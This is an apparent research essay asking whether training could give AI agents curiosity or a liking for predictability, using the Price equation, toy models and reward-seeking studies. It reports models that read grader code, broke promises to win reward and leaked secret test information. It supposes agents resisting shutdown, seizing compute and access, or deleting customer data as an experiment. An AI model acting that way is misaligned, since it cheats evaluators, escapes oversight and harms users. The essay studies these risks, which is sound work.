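Infants may be curious because evolution made learning rewarding. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, distinguishes three levels in any learner, which is useful for thinking about what this would imply for machines. The top level is the mostly fixed set of instructions for how it learns, which is the genome in people and the training code in AI. The middle level stores what it has learned, in the connections between neurons or in a network's weights. The bottom level is its current activity. Evolution acts mainly on the top level. It doesn't pass on what one generation learned, but it can build reward circuits that influence what the next generation comes to value.

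If infants' interest in novelty comes from such a circuit, the machine equivalent is a line of training code, like the curiosity rewards that engineers have given to deep networks. A machine trained without that line would lack the interest, however well it predicted. Engineers could then learn from the infant experiments only that such a reward suits an animal that starts out knowing very little and has adults to keep it safe while it explores.

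Evidence that even newborns turn towards new things supports this explanation, because they have had hardly any time to learn that exploring is useful. But a newborn's turn towards a new picture may be closer to Sokolov's orienting reflex than to curiosity.

The other explanation is that any learner with future uses for information would seek it. Someone who moves to a new town explores the streets in her first weeks because she will use them for years. Karni and colleagues' model treats infants similarly, multiplying the information in a stimulus by the infant's need for it. If this is right, the argument from infants to machines is stronger, since an agent that can learn during a long task has the same reason to explore. However, it should explore only while the information is likely to be worth the effort of getting it. Learning to predict would help the agent work out what it could learn,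 but its reason to explore would come from the task.

Both explanations could be true of infants, if evolution made learning rewarding because information is usually useful. Infants would then sometimes explore even when it doesn't help them. Similarly, if an engineer adds a curiosity bonus to speed up an agent's learning, the agent may also explore when it doesn't help.

Step 5 has another problem. Even if predictive learning did cause curiosity in a learner that controls its own eyes, a language model doesn't choose its training text, so it couldn't become curious in that way until it started to act.

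### How an agent could come to explore

Training could still produce an exploratory goal without any such effect of prediction, most simply when exploring helps with a task. Suppose engineers train an agent to repair unfamiliar machines, and it succeeds more often when it tests the switches before taking anything apart. Training will then make it test switches more often. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses about future agents, includes knowledge, power and resources among the goals that are useful in so many settings that agents with very different aims might pursue them.

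The agent may learn a cruder rule than its designers intended. The same list describes a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right, so going to the top-right corner worked just as well as looking for cheese. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Similarly, if nearly every unfamiliar switch in the repair training turned out to matter, the agent might learn to test every unfamiliar switch, and keep doing so in a power station.

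An intrinsic reward could also leave a lasting preference. Pope explains why people like ice cream in these terms. Evolution built circuits that respond to sugar and fat, and when someone eats ice cream, those circuits reward her and make her more inclined to look for it again. A curiosity bonus similarly changes an agent's weights during training. If engineers stop training and switch off the bonus, the weights stay as they are, and the agent explores as before. If they continue training without the bonus, the habit should weaken, because exploring that wastes time will earn less reward than doing the task.

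Some curious agents would lose their curiosity as soon as they could no longer forecast their own errors. The agent that Haber and colleagues built to play with objects, for example, used those forecasts to choose each action. Most deep-network agents don't calculate a curiosity bonus when they act, so their habit of exploring could outlast the bonus. To find out how long it lasts, researchers could train two copies of an agent, one with the bonus and one without, until they did equally well at a task. They could then remove the bonus, continue training both, and count how often each opened doors that led nowhere useful.

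Finally, an agent can imitate curious people, like the robot that opens unmarked doors because visitors in stories do. Such a habit may depend on the role the model is playing. But because the agent already investigates now and then, reinforcement learning can reward it when investigating helps, and the habit might then last when the model plays other roles.

### Which tendencies reinforcement learning spreads

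This dependence on what an agent already does has a simple mathematical form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the word "trait" for any measurable property of a model's responses or internal activity. They show that a trait's average level changes during training according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the response, the equation is

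$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes the response's probability. The covariance is positive if training tends to favour responses with the trait.

Suppose an agent investigates before acting in 20 per cent of its attempts. It succeeds in 70 per cent of those attempts and 45 per cent of the others, so it succeeds half the time overall. If a training step makes each successful attempt 1.1 times as likely and each failed one 0.9 times as likely, the share of attempts that begin with an investigation rises from 20 to 20.8 per cent. If investigating made no difference to success, the share would stay at 20 per cent. If the agent never investigated, the share would stay at zero, because the training step only changes how likely the agent is to repeat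 attempts it already makes.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't contribute to success. Suppose an agent's more careful attempts tend to succeed and also tend to include looking through unrelated files. Training will then make the agent look through those files more often, although doing so doesn't help. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with good answers and less common when the correlation was negative.

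They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test, which nobody had intended. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is much better than a guess, so following it probably helped the model earn its reward and did not just happen to accompany good answers. A habit of exploring could spread in either way, by helping an agent earn reward or by happening to accompany behavior that does.

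The Price equation can't forecast which traits will spread, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model that the training step produces. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to forecast when training will favor reward-seeking, in which an agent reasons about how its work will be scored and acts to raise the score. The toy model compares this general strategy with local skills that an agent learns for particular environments. More varied training makes the general strategy more likely to win, provided that the strategy gives the agent an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as the local skills do.

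An example with invented numbers shows why variety could matter. Suppose an agent divides 1,000 attempts equally among several games. In each attempt, it practices both a general strategy and a trick that works only in that game. Practicing the general strategy in one game improves its use in every other game by a fifth as much.

| Number of games | Practice with each local trick | Effective practice with the general strategy, per game |
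|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 280 |
| 100 | 10 | 208 |

The post notes that the same reasoning could apply to other patterns of thought that help in much of the training. Finding out how an unfamiliar system works before acting on it seems to be one such pattern, so varied training may favour investigation too. The post calls several of the toy model's assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at one strategy never improves the other. One commenter objected that the model also leaves out the effort a general strategy takes. If that strategy works only when the agent also has the local skill, the agent may do better to spend its effort on the local skill.

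In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a fuller framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They also predict that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that reinforcement can spread a general strategy of this kind. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks, while company leaders preferred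 honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A model that cares what the grader rewards should behave differently in the two cases.

In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
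| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version already broke the promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the largest effect came from teaching it that the grader valued honesty. Versions from later in training also followed the grader more often on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and company leaders. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

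The effect may not be universal. The blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find it. The two models differ in many ways, and it isn't yet clear which difference matters.

None of these experiments measured curiosity, but they make it more plausible that reinforcement could turn investigation into a general habit, since investigating is useful in many tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to get something else. It is just as hard to tell whether an agent seeks information for its own sake or for a task, as long as the information remains useful for the task.

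### A learned preference for the predictable

Training might instead produce an agent that prefers predictable surroundings. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested, calling it a wild guess, that a system trained hard to predict people might come to like odd, simplified things that it counts as human but that are much easier to predict than real people.

Pope thinks that training to minimise a loss almost never produces a goal of minimising it. He points out that people's brains also learn to predict what they will see, yet nobody decides to sit in a dark room to make their visual cortex more accurate. He adds that when a prompt gives language models some influence over their future training data, they choose texts that suit the role the prompt has given them, rather than the most predictable ones. Pope compares this with water, which flows downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds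 to flow further down.

Readers of the post objected that people do sometimes want their surroundings to be more predictable. One remembered a school history class with so many conversations going on that he wished for fewer, so he could better follow what was happening. Another thought people want a mixture, because they get bored when life is too predictable and overwhelmed when it isn't predictable enough.

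Pope later added that he had overstated his case about people. He suggests two ways people could learn to dislike unpredictability. Some reward circuits may respond to the brain's own activity, which could reflect how predictable a scene is. Or unpredictable periods may often come shortly before something bad, so people come to dislike the unpredictability itself. He still thinks few people care much about the long-run accuracy of their visual predictions.

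The exchange weakens the case for a strong preference for predictability but doesn't rule out a mild one. Someone who slightly preferred predictable surroundings would still leave a dark room, because people also want food, company and entertainment. A commenter made the related point that prediction is only one of many influences on what people learn to want, so it may affect a language model's preferences more than a person's. Yudkowsky's guess was also about liking things that are easy to predict, which is different from wanting to predict accurately, since a person may like simple tunes without caring how well she predicts them.

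Pope's second mechanism could easily operate in an artificial agent. Suppose a coding agent succeeds 55 per cent of the time when it uses only familiar tools and 30 per cent of the time when it tries a tool whose output it can't predict. By the Price equation, training will make it stick to familiar tools. If it generalises from this, it may also avoid unfamiliar files, websites and requests. It would have learned this caution from the reward, not directly from the prediction loss.

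### A test with a known last move

We should be able to tell whether an agent explores for its own sake or to use what it finds by watching what it does when it has no further use for the information. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at each step. The familiar button always gives a reward of 0.6. The other button, which the agent has never tried, has its own fixed reward, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so a single press reveals it.

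The new button pays 0.5 on average, so trying it costs 0.1. If it turns out to pay more than 0.6, the agent can use it from then on, and otherwise it can go back to the familiar button. The expected gain at each later step is

$$\int_{0.6}^{1}(v-0.6)\,dv = \frac{0.4^2}{2} = 0.08$$

With $n$ steps left after the trial, trying the new button is therefore worth $0.08n - 0.1$.

| Steps left after the trial | Expected benefit of trying the new button |
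|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.70 |

An agent that cares only about its total payment will try the new button if at least two steps remain afterwards. An agent that tries it at the last step gives up 0.1, on average, to learn something it can't use, which suggests that it values the information itself.

The point at which an agent stops exploring also gives a rough measure of how much it values finding out. If it tries the new button with one step left but not with none, finding out is worth between 0.02 and 0.10 to it. An agent that refuses with three steps left gives up an expected 0.14. It may prefer the predictable, or it may dislike risk. To check, researchers could offer a button that gives a random reward at each press, with odds the agent already knows. An agent that dislikes risk should avoid that button too, even though it is not new.

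A press at the last step could also be a mistake, made because the agent lost count or pressed at random. Or the agent might have learned to press anything new, much as the maze network learned to go to the top-right corner. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding two more buttons at the last step. The agent knows from experience that one of them gives a reward of 0.5. The other is new but correctly labelled as giving 0.5. Pressing either leaves the agent worse off by the same 0.1 as pressing the unlabelled button, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

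| Buttons the agent often presses at the last step, instead of taking 0.6 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three, about equally | Mistakes or random choice |
| Both new buttons, but not the old one | A habit of pressing new things |
| Only the unlabelled new button | A wish to find out what it pays |

Even an agent that presses only the unlabelled button may expect to use what it learns later, perhaps in another game with the same buttons. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their technique to study tendencies besides reward-seeking, and it could help here. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on documents describing how its discoveries carry over to later games, and another on documents describing how they are deleted. Any difference in how much the two copies explore would reflect the expected usefulness of information. If the second copy still gave up reward to explore,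 curiosity for its own sake would be a better explanation.

Putting these beliefs in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model might recognise the test and behave as the testers seem to want. Researchers would also have to change the role the model plays. If it stops pressing the new button when the prompt tells it to play an incurious night watchman, it was probably imitating curious people. They would also need to repeat the test with files, shops or rooms instead of buttons, because a preference limited to buttons would not amount to a drive.

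Researchers can't use this test on infants in looking-time experiments, because an eight-month-old wouldn't understand being told how many pictures are left. This is one reason the two explanations of infants' curiosity are hard to tell apart.

### What could go wrong, and what could go right

Some experiments can't be undone. Suppose the agent in the button game has 100 steps left after the trial, and trying the new button might break the machine so that no button ever gives a reward again. The agent's expected total is 68.5 if it tries the new button and the machine survives, and 60.6 if it sticks to the familiar one. Trying the new button is therefore better on average as long as the chance of breaking the machine is below about 11 per cent. That is a large risk, even though the agent itself would bear the loss. If it deletes a customer's records to see whether the backup works, the loss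 falls on the customer, and the agent has no reason to hold back unless its training penalised such damage.

An agent that is curious for its own sake may run an experiment even if the answer is useless. If it is also far-sighted, it would have a reason to protect whatever it could still learn from, but also a reason to resist being switched off, since it would learn nothing afterwards.

Gathering information also takes money and computing time, and there is always more to gather. An agent asked to estimate the cost of repairing a bridge could run simulations for weeks to reduce its uncertainty from 2 per cent to 1. If it wants the estimate only to help someone decide whether to repair the bridge, it should stop once a better figure would no longer change the decision. An agent whose goal is to know more has no such reason to stop, and might try to get more computers and wider access to data.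 If it seeks out prediction error, it could waste those resources on noise, such as by reading server logs full of random identification codes.

The best-documented problem so far can arise without curiosity for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 from the same training run sometimes looked for the program that would grade their work and read it, in up to a third of attempts on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. These models were seeking information that would help them score well, so making their exploration more useful and less playful would not have prevented the problem.

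An agent that preferred predictable surroundings would have other faults. It might avoid testing its own code because a test could fail in a way it didn't expect. It might also try to make people more predictable, as the flour forecaster could do by accident, perhaps by discouraging its users from changing their plans.

A tendency to seek information can also make an agent safer. An agent that investigates an unexpected result is more likely to discover that it has misunderstood the task or made a mistake. It also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a folder, and the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance she meant a different one. If deleting the wrong folder would lose her an hour, going ahead loses her 12 minutes on average, while asking takes one minute. An agent that cares about her time will ask, even if it has no interest in the answer for its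 own sake.

But that agent has to know that it might be wrong. If it is overconfident and puts the chance of a mistake at 1 per cent, it will expect to lose only 36 seconds by going ahead, and it won't ask. Engineers could compensate with a small reward for checking, but this would lead to some unnecessary questions. They could then use a version of the button game to test whether the agent had learned to check when checking helps, or had come to value the answers themselves.
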